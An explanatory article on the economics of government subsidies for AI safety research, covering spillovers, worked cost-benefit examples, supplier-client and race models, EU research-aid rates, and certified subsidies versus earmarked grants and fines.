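# Government subsidies for AI safety research that benefits rivals and the public

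## Why developers may do too little safety work, and why it is hard to buy

An AI safety subsidy is public money for work that makes artificial intelligence less harmful. It can go to AI developers (companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) or to outside universities and institutes. The argument for it comes from general research policy. A developer bears the whole cost of its own safety work, while competitors, customers and bystanders get part of the benefit without paying. A company that weighs only its own gains will therefore do less safety work than would be best for society. A government can pay for more, but it cannot easily tell how much real safety work its money buys.

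Safety work is research and engineering meant to reduce the harm AI systems may cause, as opposed to work that makes them more capable. The boundary between the two is not clear, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. RLHF began as a safety technique and also made chatbots much more helpful.

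A spillover is a benefit of one developer's safety work that goes to competitors, users or the public without payment. Some spillovers are public goods. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues define a public good as something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. Their standard example is a stable climate. Each company can free-ride on a public good, letting others pay for it and enjoying the result. A safety technique is not a public good while its developer keeps it secret, but publishing it makes it one. A lower chance of catastrophe is a public good whether or not anyone publishes.

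### Where the benefit goes

Rivals gain when they can use a method that somebody else paid to develop. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that economists find spillovers more often with intangible assets such as algorithms than with other assets, and safety research is mostly intangible. Basic research also has large upfront costs, which a company that copies the result avoids. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance, but his argument here is the usual one for public research grants. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, but even firms that invest heavily tend to invest less than would be best for society. The commentary lists interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, among the fields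 that offer little short-term return to any one company.

Developers can keep rivals from benefiting from their safety research by not publishing it. Delaney and colleagues point out that published safety results may help competitors, and that some would show attackers how to get round a defence. Secrecy lets a developer keep more of the value of its work, but every rival then has to repeat that work.

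Users gain from safer products, which gives companies some incentive to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing client firms, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancellations damages the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay for safety, either by tuning the model on its own data or through the supplier's fee. The supplier's safety training helps every client, while a client's tuning helps only that client. But because the supplier invests before bargaining over fees, it has to share the value of its training with the clients.

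The shortfall can be large. In one case, Tsoy's formulas imply that a supplier gathers a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's joint profit. This case assumes that the supplier has half the bargaining power and charges flat fees, that its clients still do some tuning of their own, and that 100 of its data points are only as useful as 10 of a client's (the square root). Competition generally pushes the clients to invest more than the amount that would maximise joint profit. Whether a company does too little therefore depends on the company and the kind of work, and Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk.

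Trout similarly concedes that customers reward safety they can see. A developer that eliminated hallucination (the presentation of invented claims as fact) would win a great deal of business, so competition should produce plenty of effort on such failures. The reward is weaker for addressing risks that are remote or hidden in a complex system, because business customers have a harder time judging them.

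The third group of beneficiaries is everyone a disaster would hurt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a market failure. Private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. If a system helps someone make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. Competition further weakens the incentive to invest in safety, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one.

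The report recommends no policy. Its explanation of why developers may do too little safety work supports a subsidy if that work is viewed as a free benefit to bystanders, and fines or liability if it is viewed as reducing a risk that the developer imposes on them.

A disaster would also hurt AI developers themselves. Trout recounts that after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the public and regulators in each country turned against the whole industry, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. A shared reputation is a public good within an industry, so a careless developer can benefit from the others' precautions. Trout grants that no AI accident of this kind had occurred when he wrote, and the comparison remains an analogy. His more direct evidence of neglect includes a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted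 safety research to have more or much more priority. The survey reports the opinions of people close to the work, but it doesn't measure how large the shortfall is.

### How far different kinds of work spill over

Tuning one chatbot to refuse to explain how to commit a crime brings only small benefits to others, including the people the crime would have hurt. The adjustments fit one model, rivals cannot easily reuse them, and the developer gets much of the benefit through fewer embarrassing incidents and less trouble with regulators. Safety training on a model that many client firms use benefits more people, and the developer recovers some of that value through fees.

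Defences against adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to break a model's safeguards) could in principle help every developer. How much they help depends on whether the developer that builds them is willing to risk sharing them.

A published interpretability method is near the top of the scale because any developer or university can apply it to other models, and Delaney and colleagues consider such work relatively unproblematic to publish. A shared test is also near the top, because once somebody has built a good test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon, every developer and regulator can run it. But developers have some reason to design tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass, and these weak tests spread just as easily as good ones.

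The benefit a developer can capture seems to explain only part of what it publishes. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Work on human feedback, which also makes products better, accounted for 39 percent, and research on how several AI systems interact accounted for none. But interpretability, which has high spillovers, came second with 24 percent, most of it from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues explain this by saying that impressive work helps to recruit researchers and that the company's values and history favour it. The count is two years old and covers only published papers, but it is a reason not to assume that a developer would do none of the high-spillover work without public money.

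### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends *e* on safety work that is worth 20√*e* in total to everyone, including the developer. The square root represents diminishing returns, so four times the work brings twice the benefit. The developer captures a quarter of the benefit, 5√*e*, through sales, reputation and its own lower risk. These figures are invented, and a unit could be a million dollars.

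Left alone, the developer maximises 5√*e* − *e*. It stops when one more unit of work brings in exactly what it costs, which is when 5/(2√*e*) = 1, so *e* = 6.25. The ideal amount for society maximises 20√*e* − *e*, which requires 10/√*e* = 1, so *e* = 100. The developer keeps a quarter of the benefit and does a sixteenth of the ideal amount of work.

Now suppose the government pays 75 percent of the cost of all true safety work. The developer maximises 5√*e* − 0.25*e*, so the condition becomes 5/(2√*e*) = 0.25, which gives *e* = 100. The government pays 75 and the developer pays 25. Total benefit rises from 50 to 200.

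Without verification, the developer can claim the subsidy by relabelling, which means reporting ordinary spending as safety spending. The government has capped eligible spending at 100, and the developer already spends far more than that on making its models more capable. It reports 93.75 of this spending as safety work, adds the 6.25 it really spends on safety, and collects the full 75. More real safety work would not increase the grant, because the claim has already reached the cap. The developer therefore again maximises 5√*e* − *e*, and still does only 6.25 of safety work.

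Removing the cap would not fix the scheme. The developer would again receive a 75 percent subsidy for real safety work and do 100 units of it, but the government would also pay 75 percent of any capability spending the developer relabeled as safety work.

Auditors may catch some false claims and miss others. If the developer can falsely claim only 40 units without being caught, it is better off doing real work for the remaining 60.

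| Case | Real safety work | Total benefit | Benefit minus cost of work | Grant | Developer's profit from safety work and grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 6.25 | 50 | 43.75 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 75% subsidy, all work genuine | 100 | 200 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 75% subsidy, 40 units relabelled | 60 | 154.9 | 94.9 | 75 | 53.7 |
| 75% subsidy, unlimited relabelling | 6.25 | 50 | 43.75 | 75 | 81.25 |

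The grant moves money from taxpayers to the developer, so it leaves benefit minus cost unchanged unless collecting the tax does damage of its own. The developer earns more than three times as much by relabelling everything as by doing the work, so it has a strong incentive to relabel. Imperfect checks preserve most of the gain because returns diminish, making the first units of real work the most valuable. The example assumes the speed of capability work stays fixed, but a subsidised developer or its rivals might respond by speeding up.

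### Setting the rate and paying for real work

A grant's rate has to match the spillover, because a developer chooses the socially best amount of safety work when the share of the cost it pays equals the share of the benefit it keeps. In the example, the developer keeps 25 percent of the benefit, so the right rate is 75 percent. No government knows with any precision what share a developer keeps.

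Setting the wrong subsidy rate is expensive even if every claim is honest. Suppose the developer actually captures half the benefit. Without a subsidy, it would do 25 units of work, which would cost 25 and be worth 100 in total, for a net gain of 75. The 75 percent subsidy raises this to 400 units, which cost 400 and are worth 400, leaving no net gain. A single rate for both refusal tuning and interpretability is bound to be wrong for at least one of them.

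The other problem is ensuring that the money pays for real safety work. A government would normally use a conditional grant, which it pays only if the recipient meets stated terms on spending, results, publication or access. Such terms are useful only if somebody can check them, and outsiders cannot establish the amount or quality of much safety work well enough to enforce a contract on it. Economists call such unverifiable effort non-contractible. Bengio and colleagues list what developers know and outsiders often do not, including the training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. Even researchers inside the companies cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output, and existing tests do not reliably find dangerous capabilities before release. A developer could therefore disclose everything it knows and still be unable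 to prove how much safer its work had made a model.

Paying for work that outsiders can measure can draw effort away from work they can't. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016), a university explainer, illustrates this with a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. A school that rewards teachers heavily for test scores may get higher scores but less effort on creativity, which nobody can measure well. A grant that pays per paper or by benchmark score encourages the same shift away from slow research with uncertain results.

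Ordinary research policy also has to deal with both spillovers and hidden effort. *Optimal Taxation and R&D Policies* (Akcigit, Hanley and Stantcheva, 2022) studies firms that differ in how productive their research is, which each firm knows but the government does not. In this model, the government cannot correct the spillovers perfectly. But in estimates from company and patent data, a simple corporate tax combined with a research subsidy whose rate falls as spending rises does almost as well as the best policy available. This result is less encouraging for safety subsidies than for research subsidies in general, because the model assumes that the government can observe research spending, whereas developers could label other spending as safety work.

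Five views on what to do give these two problems different weight. The simplest is that government should share the cost of developers' safety work to correct the spillover, and accept some waste. A second is that government should pay a developer only once an auditor certifies that it will reach, or has reached, a set level of safety. A third is that government should avoid having to measure effort, either by rewarding results or by adding public money to private contributions under a fixed rule. Those who distrust payments to developers would instead fund outside researchers, who can publish what they find and have no capability budget to relabel as safety spending. The last view is that developers create the risk and should bear the cost of reducing it, through liability, fines or compulsory insurance.

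## The view that government should share the cost of developers' safety work

Under cost-sharing, the government pays part of what a developer spends on safety and the developer pays the rest. The public share can be a grant for a named project or a tax credit, which reduces a company's tax bill by a fraction of its safety spending. A grant would normally be earmarked, so the developer could spend it only on safety work. Supporters expect some of the money to be wasted on work the developer would have done anyway and on work that has little to do with safety, but they think doing too little safety work would be worse.

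### Why pay developers

Spillovers are the main argument for sharing the cost. Trout lists them among the forces that distort a developer's choices, along with large upfront costs and a race for market share that unbalances research budgets. He thinks the market fails most badly with catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer.

Upfront costs are a separate problem from spillovers, though they make the spillover problem worse. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models costs $60 million to develop, however many companies use it, and three developers would each gain $30 million from having it. The method is worth $90 million to them together, but none of them will spend $60 million to gain $30 million, and each would be happy for another to pay for it. A grant of slightly more than $30 million is enough to make one developer go ahead, and the other two benefit if the grant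 requires publication. A grant of $20 million achieves nothing, because the developer would still lose $10 million. With costs like these, a government that shares too little of the cost may get no extra work.

The compulsory insurance that Trout favours could also pay for such work. Insurers in other industries have paid for safety research, and a single insurer covering all the large developers would benefit from a new safety method no matter which developer used it.

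The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that market failure justifies federal funding for research on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that a system is safe. It says philanthropy is too small to fund this work. As a precedent, it points to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research, and credits NIH funding with increasing the number of patents without crowding out private investment. But the NIH mostly funds universities and medical centres, so the precedent supports public research money in general better than it supports payments to companies.

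The practical reason to pay developers in particular is that they have the most capable models, the computing power to run large experiments on them, and many of the people who know how they were trained. Some safety work, such as changing the training data, is also part of building a model. An outside institute cannot do this work on a company's model, though it can study the finished model if the developer gives it access. These advantages also make developers hard to supervise.

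### A supplier and its clients

Tsoy's model of one AI supplier and several competing client firms shows what a subsidy to a developer would do when its customers also work on safety. The model has four steps:

1. The supplier decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. It bargains with each client separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client decides how much safety data of its own to add.
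4. The clients compete for customers.

Everyone maximises profit and looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the model from the last step backwards.

A client's cost of producing one unit is *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*, where *a* covers ordinary production and the accidents that no amount of training would prevent. The second term is the cost of avoidable accidents, which falls as the effective amount of safety data, *N*, grows. Tsoy takes this form from scaling laws, the observed patterns in how a model's errors shrink as its training data grows.

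The client and the supplier both contribute to *N*, which equals *k* + *n*^*ρ*. The client's own data points, *k*, count in full because they fit its business. The supplier's points, *n*, are more general, and *ρ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well they transfer. If *ρ* is one half, 2,500 of the supplier's points count as much as 50 of the client's.

Each client adds data until one more point costs as much as the accidents it would prevent. Its target for *N* is therefore (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)), where *A* is how strongly its profit depends on its production cost and *λ* is the price of one of its own data points. The target doesn't depend on what the supplier has done, so if the supplier's training becomes worth 10 more points to a client, the client collects 10 fewer. Total safety never falls, but it rises only once the supplier's training alone exceeds the target and the clients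 have stopped adding data.

The supplier does too little training because it has to pay for it before bargaining over fees. With half the bargaining power, it bears the full cost but receives half of the benefit. The clients as a group would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone. The shortfall is worse under fees per token (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) than under flat subscriptions, because per-token fees leave the supplier a smaller share of the gain.

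A hypothetical example illustrates the implications for subsidies. Ten clients pay flat fees to a supplier that has half the bargaining power, with *ρ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1. A data point costs the supplier 1 and a client 20, and each client aims for 100 effective points.

| Case | Supplier's data points | Their worth to each client | Each client's own points | Total safety level | Cost of all safety work | Government pays |
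|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 12,500 | 0 |
| Half the supplier's cost | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Three quarters of the supplier's cost | 15,870 | 126 | 0 | 126 | 15,870 | 11,900 |
| Half the clients' cost | 625 | 25 | 116 | 141 | 23,900 | 11,600 |

If the government pays half the supplier's cost, the supplier collects four times as much safety data, but the clients' chatbots end up exactly as safe as before. Society still gains, because the supplier does once what ten clients were each doing separately, so the same level of safety costs a fifth less. A government that looked only at the supplier's safety work would badly overestimate the subsidy's benefit.

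For about the same public money, paying half of the clients' costs produces more safety than paying three quarters of the supplier's, although the work itself costs 50% more. Tsoy finds that, in general, subsidizing the clients raises total safety as long as they add their own data, and subsidizing the supplier raises it once the clients have stopped adding data.

Which case is more realistic probably depends on the product. In the model, a supplier with enough clients does so much safety training that the clients add none. A large developer sells to many businesses, and many of these may do little safety training themselves. If so, subsidising the developer would make those businesses' products safer. It would do less for banks or hospitals that already tune their models carefully.

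### Subsidies compared with audits and fines

An audit can require the supplier to do a minimum amount of safety training. If the minimum in the example is 10,000 data points, the audit produces the same amount of training as the half subsidy without spending public money on the work. The ten clients together gain 5,000 either way, because they no longer need their own data and pay only part of the saving back in fees. The supplier gains 2,500 with the subsidy but loses 2,500 with the audit. The government could recover the 5,000 it spends on the subsidy by taxing the clients, and nobody would be worse off than without the scheme. Tsoy makes the more cautious point that taxes on the participants could finance part of a subsidy to the supplier.

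A government can also set a safety standard for the clients' finished products. This has an effect only if the standard is higher than the level the clients already choose. In that case, the clients do the extra safety work needed to meet it, and the supplier does at least as much as before. If either kind of rule is too strict, the supplier may leave the market or the clients may decide not to use AI.

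Fines for accidents raise the clients' target, and so total safety, but they reduce profits. If existing liability moves from the clients to the supplier, the supplier raises its fee to cover it and nothing else changes.

A subsidy is the only one of these instruments that raises both safety and profits, but it needs public money. Tsoy counts lower profits as a drawback because they could slow the adoption of AI. Whether slower adoption is bad depends on how much harm AI does, and his main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. When he adds this harm in an appendix, he finds that it does not always justify more safety investment. A safer model is cheaper to use, so firms use it more, which leads to more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

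The comparison assumes perfect enforcement. In the model, audits catch every violation and a subsidy only lowers the price of safety data, so developers cannot relabel other work as safety work. Claims that are hard to check might weaken the subsidy more or less than they weaken audits, and the model cannot show which.

The main model also has only one supplier. Tsoy argues in an appendix that competition between suppliers would lower fees without changing the amount of safety training, provided that clients find it hard to switch. But the usual argument for cost-sharing starts from suppliers copying each other's safety methods, which they cannot do in the model. Tsoy instead studies the spillover from a supplier to its own paying customers.

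The model covers only routine accidents, where Trout expects the market to work best. A government could therefore use Tsoy's results to decide whom to subsidise for ordinary product safety, but they have little bearing on the risks that most worry supporters of a large subsidy.

### How much to spend

Arguments for spending a lot depend on catastrophic risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying values a statistical life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. If the danger is spread over the next two decades, this comes to $5,000 a year,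 or roughly 5 percent of GDP.

The 5 percent ceiling assumes that the spending removes the whole risk. If it removed only a fifth of the risk, the ceiling would be 1 percent. Jones therefore builds a fuller model and varies its assumptions, including how effective the spending is. In most of the cases he considers, the model justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight placed on the welfare of future generations.

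One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year, nearly three times the private investment in AI in the United States in 2024. There are good reasons not to read this as a budget for safety grants:

- Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and Jones's answer depends heavily on it. A field that grew very fast would probably run out of good projects and researchers.
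- The value of a statistical life comes from small risks. Applying it to a 1 percent risk assumes that people would pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times as large, which becomes doubtful when the sum is more than a year's income.
- Jones is asking what it is worth paying to reduce the risk by any means. Research at universities, government testing and international agreements could all compete with developers for the money.

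He has suggested that a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, could fund safety research, according to Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches. Developers would not like this, because they are among the largest buyers of these chips and would bear much of the cost of any grants they received.

RAND, an American research organisation, considered a much smaller sum, $10 billion, in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026). The paper is a break-even analysis, which calculates how large a programme's benefit would have to be to cover its cost and leaves readers to judge whether a benefit of that size is plausible. According to a short description on the discussion site Society Speaks, RAND asks whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits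 and costs.

At Jones's starting value of $10 million per life, a $10 billion programme would break even if it saved 1,000 lives on average. It could do this by taking a tenth of a percentage point off the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. For a disaster that would kill everyone in the United States, a reduction of about 3 in a million would be enough.

This approach doesn't require agreement on how likely a catastrophe is, since only the reduction in risk matters. But the threshold is so low that many other uses of the same $10 billion would also meet it, including grants to universities. A programme could also still fall short of it, because the reduction in risk would be zero if developers relabelled everything they claimed for and did no extra safety work.

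### Linking the rate to the kind of research

A government also has to decide what share of each project to pay. The European Union already has a rule for research in general that roughly follows spillovers. EU law restricts subsidies to companies because they can distort competition, and a member state normally has to notify the European Commission and wait for approval before paying one. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 651/2014* (2014), known as the General Block Exemption Regulation, lets governments skip these steps for certain kinds of aid. Article 25 covers research and development projects and limits the share of eligible costs that a government may pay.

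| Type of research | What it covers | Maximum share | With the bonus for wide dissemination | A possible example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | New knowledge with no direct commercial use in view | 100% | No bonus needed | A theory of how neural networks form goals |
| Industrial research | New knowledge meant for new or better products | 50% | 65% | A new method for detecting deception |
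| Experimental development | Use of existing knowledge to make new or better products | 25% | 40% | Training one chatbot to refuse dangerous requests |

The closer the work is to a product, the more of its value the company can usually keep, and the less the public pays. A company can earn the dissemination bonus of 15 percentage points by sharing its results widely, for example at conferences, in publications, in open-access repositories or as free or open-source software. Medium-sized companies can get 10 points more and small ones 20, but for industrial research and experimental development the total may not exceed 80 percent. The largest AI developers would not qualify for the size bonuses.

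In the previous section's worked example, the ideal rate of 75 percent gives a net gain of 100. At the industrial rate of 50 percent, the developer does 25 units of work and the net gain is 75. The dissemination bonus would raise the rate to 65 percent, at which the developer does 51 units and the net gain is 92. The bonus would therefore recover about two thirds of what the lower rate loses, if all the work is real. In practice, publication would also let rivals use the results, which would reduce the share of the benefit that the developer keeps and raise the ideal rate.

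The three categories are a crude guide to spillovers in AI safety. A shared test for biological-weapons risk has high spillovers, but it might count as experimental development because it applies existing knowledge. A fixed scale also gives companies a reason to describe product work as fundamental research. Article 25 does not distinguish safety research from capability research. A developer could receive the same 50 percent for research that makes its models more powerful, so a government that wanted to favour safety would have to add that distinction itself.

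The text in force in October 2026 is the consolidated version of July 2023. The European Commission plans to adopt a replacement at the end of 2026 and bring it into force on 1 January 2027. Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, a legal commentary, calls the draft's more generous rates for small amounts of research aid a major innovation. Akcigit and colleagues found that a similar design, in which the rate falls as spending rises, works well for research subsidies in general. The draft's rates would favour start-ups and small safety companies over the developers that train the largest models.

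Under Article 25, a government can pay part of a project's costs whether or not the research succeeds. This suits fundamental research, where failure is common and often informative. But a government could pay the full permitted share of a developer's safety training and get a model that is no safer. For this reason, some would have the government pay only after an auditor has certified the result.

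## The view that government should pay only for certified safety

Supporters of certified subsidies want the government to pay for a level of safety that an auditor confirms. They object to cost-sharing because it subsidizes spending on safety, whatever the result. A developer can spend a grant exactly as agreed and still release a more dangerous model, because the grant frees the developer's other money for the race to build a more powerful one.

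The main formal support for this view comes from a model of that race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) shows that cheaper computing power can make a disaster more likely. A follow-up by the same researchers compares several conditions a government could attach to its funding.

### A race in which one failure harms everyone

Jensen illustrates the problem with a game in *Safety and performance with competing managers*. Two companies each earn 1 if both act safely. Either can take a risk that triples its own payoff but creates a 50 percent chance that both get nothing. If only one takes the risk, it expects 1.5 and the other expects 0.5. If both do, each expects 0.75, because there are two independent chances of failure. Each company does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, so both take it and end up worse off than if neither had.

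In the full model, each developer decides how much computing power to buy and how to split it between safety and performance. One developer's expected payoff is

*u* = *σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

- *u* is the expected payoff, on a scale where winning the race is worth 1.
- *σ* is the probability that no developer causes a disaster. It is the product of each developer's own chance of avoiding one.
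- *q* is this developer's chance of winning, which equals its share of all developers' total performance.
- *d* is what a disaster would cost this developer.
- *r* is the price of a unit of computing power.
- *X*ₛ and *X*ₚ are the units this developer uses for safety and for performance.

A developer that makes its own system safer creates a spillover by raising *σ* for everyone, but it pays the whole cost itself and falls behind in the race if it diverts computing power from performance to safety. Jensen and colleagues also solve a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

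### When cheaper computing power lowers safety

Two further equations link computing power to results. Performance is *p* = *BX*ₚ^*β*, and safety is *s* = *AX*ₛ^*α*/*p*^*θ*. Safety means the odds that a developer avoids a disaster, so *s* = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, while *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

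Putting the first equation into the second gives

*s* = (*A*/*B*^*θ*) × *X*ₛ^*α*/*X*ₚ^(*θβ*)

If a developer doubles both kinds of work, its odds change by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*), so they improve when *θ* is less than *α*/*β* and worsen when it is greater. Cheaper computing power leads developers to buy more for both purposes, so among identical developers it lowers safety when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but its abstract and formal result agree with the derivation.

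Suppose *α* and *β* are both one half, and two developers each have nine-to-one odds of avoiding disaster. The chance of no disaster is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. The price of computing power then halves, and each developer buys twice as much for each purpose. If *θ* is one half, each developer's odds improve to 10.7 to one and the chance of no disaster rises to 84 percent. If *θ* is 2, the odds worsen to 6.4 to one and the chance falls to 75 percent.

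The model does not establish which case is realistic. Jensen and colleagues cite 2022 work by Bai and colleagues in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew. This is mildly encouraging, but it concerns chatbots' ordinary behaviour and is only weak evidence about whether much more capable systems would be harder to control.

### Helping one developer

A government could also subsidise computing power for a single developer. A small subsidy can lower safety for the reason above, but a very large one raises it, because rivals become practically unable to compete. The favoured developer no longer has to put most of its resources into performance, and can use the cheap computing power to make its system very safe. In the model, the chance of a disaster falls towards zero as the price this developer pays for computing power falls towards zero.

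This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If a more powerful model is worth more, as it usually is to a company that sells access, the developer has a reason to keep improving performance after its rivals have given up. The policy also amounts to creating a monopoly with public money, and the analysis leaves out any harm from that. In newer racing models, such as the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), extra resources can likewise raise or lower risk, depending on how many firms compete.

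When the subsidy is more modest, it matters who gets it. Jensen and colleagues study a 50 percent discount for one of two developers. If safety gets much harder as performance rises, they find it safer to subsidise the developer that is more efficient at producing performance. Helping the less efficient one brings the two closer together, and both then cut corners on safety. But where the trade-off between safety and performance is strongest, subsidising neither is safer still.

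Subsidizing the developer that cares more about safety can backfire. The less careful rival falls further behind and cuts corners to catch up, and the careful developer's extra safety work may not make up for this. If the less careful developer gets the subsidy instead, its lead lets it spend more on safety, while its careful rival will not sacrifice much safety to catch up.

How often this happens depends on what makes a developer careful. Jensen and colleagues define a careful developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising that developer is better if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ less, subsidising the rival can be better. An appendix instead defines a careful developer as one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Under that definition, subsidising the less careful developer is often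 better.

In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen questions this result because he suspects it depends on developers staying in the race, and remaining dangerous, even when they are far behind. In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a developer that knows it cannot lead drops out. If real developers also dropped out when far behind, helping the careful developer would look much better. The researchers also checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them in general. The result is still a good reason not to give unconditional money to whichever developer has the best reputation for safety.

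### Earmarked subsidies, certified subsidies and penalties

Jensen's plain-language summary of the 2023 paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that subsidies with conditions are probably much better. The follow-up, which he summarises in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, considers three policies:

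- An earmarked subsidy lowers the price of computing power and other inputs, but only for safety research.
- A certified subsidy goes to developers whose spending plans would meet a safety threshold, according to an outside auditor. It covers part of all their spending, including spending on performance.
- A penalty falls on developers that fail the same kind of audit, and those that pass get nothing.

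All three generally do more for safety than a discount that developers can use as they like. Certified subsidies and penalties can also be significantly more cost-effective than earmarked ones and produce significantly more safety.

A hypothetical case, solved with the 2023 formula, shows how this can happen. Winning is worth 1,000 to each of two identical developers, and a disaster would cost each of them 1,000. As before, *α* and *β* are one half, but *θ* is now 1. Without any policy, each developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. The certified subsidy gives a developer a fixed grant of 54 for reaching odds of 18 to one against a disaster, and the penalty fines a developer 54 for falling short. All amounts are per developer, with computing power valued at its full price.

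| Policy | Performance work | Safety work | Public cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 61 | 0 | 19% | 114 |
| Half-price computing power for any use | 81 | 122 | 101 | 19% | 114 |
| Half-price computing power for safety only | 51 | 107 | 54 | 16% | 150 |
| Grant for reaching the safety level | 16 | 96 | 54 | 10% | 288 |
| Fine for missing the safety level | 16 | 96 | 0 | 10% | 234 |

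The general discount doubles both kinds of work, which speeds up the race but leaves safety unchanged because *θ* equals *α*/*β* in this case.

The earmarked subsidy raises safety work by about three quarters, but it also raises performance work by a quarter, even though no public money may go to performance. In the model, a discount on safety inputs has the same effect as making the developer better at safety research. Cheaper safety work lets the developer race harder, and the more powerful systems that result are harder to make safe, which cancels part of the gain.

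The certified subsidy costs the same as the earmarked subsidy and cuts the risk more than three times as much. A developer has to reach the threshold however powerful its system is, so each extra unit of performance requires more safety work. Both developers respond by cutting performance work by 60 percent. They do slightly less safety work than under the earmarked subsidy, but that work achieves more because their systems are less powerful.

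The numbers are invented, and the case assumes an auditor who can measure the odds of disaster exactly, which nobody can do. It also assumes that society loses nothing when the systems perform less well, although slower progress would delay whatever good they might do. A government that highly values fast progress might prefer the earmarked subsidy.

### Why developers might agree to it

The payoffs in the table suggest that developers could want such a scheme. If both reached the safety level without any grant or fine, each would expect a payoff of 234, about twice what it expects without a policy. But neither can rely on the other to do so, because a developer that returned to racing while its rival complied would expect about 275. The grant or the fine makes it more profitable to comply.

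Jensen argues more generally that developers may prefer harsher penalties if these are needed to stop their competitors from cutting corners. The argument fails if an important competitor is outside the scheme, for example because it is based in another country. A subsidy also has no effect on developers that choose not to apply. *Both eyes open* (2023), which proposes a market of private regulators, similarly concedes that when a company's risks fall on others, voluntary safety agreements cannot replace targets that apply to every company.

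In the table, the fine looks better than the grant because it achieves the same safety without public money. Other race models are less favourable to fines. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han and colleagues find that punishment can slow unsafe developers but can also reduce innovation through over-regulation. Rewards for safe conduct can speed up development while keeping it safe. *Voluntary safety commitments* similarly warns against applying sanctions unconditionally. A mistaken fine could drive out a useful product, but a developer wrongly refused a grant is no worse off than before.

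### Why the auditor must judge safety after the subsidy

A simpler scheme would subsidize developers that are already safer than others, but the subsidy could make them less safe than they were when they qualified. In the earlier example with *θ* = 2, a developer with safety odds of nine to one might qualify for half-price computing power, buy twice as much for both purposes, and end up with odds of 6.4 to one. Rivals that did not qualify might also take more risks to keep up.

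The follow-up's certified subsidy avoids both problems. A developer qualifies only if it will still meet the threshold after receiving the subsidy. The offer is also open to every developer, so a less careful one can earn the money by becoming safer instead of competing without help against a subsidised rival.

A developer can change its plans after an audit. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026), a law professor at the University of Alabama, recalls that OpenAI publicly committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to its safety team, but later left the team with 1 to 2 percent. A government that had paid because of that commitment would have bought very little. It could instead hold back most of the money until an auditor had checked the finished system. Large developers could easily finance the work in the meantime, though a small company might need part of the grant in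 advance.

### What certification saves, and what a weak test loses

The worked example from the opening section, in which the developer keeps a quarter of the benefit of its safety work, shows the effect on public spending when there is no race. Without a subsidy, the developer does 6.25 units and makes a profit of 6.25. The socially best amount, 100 units, would bring it 50 and cost it 100, for a loss of 50. A fixed grant of 56.25, which the developer gets only if it does all 100 units, is just enough to cover this loss and replace the profit it would have made without the grant.

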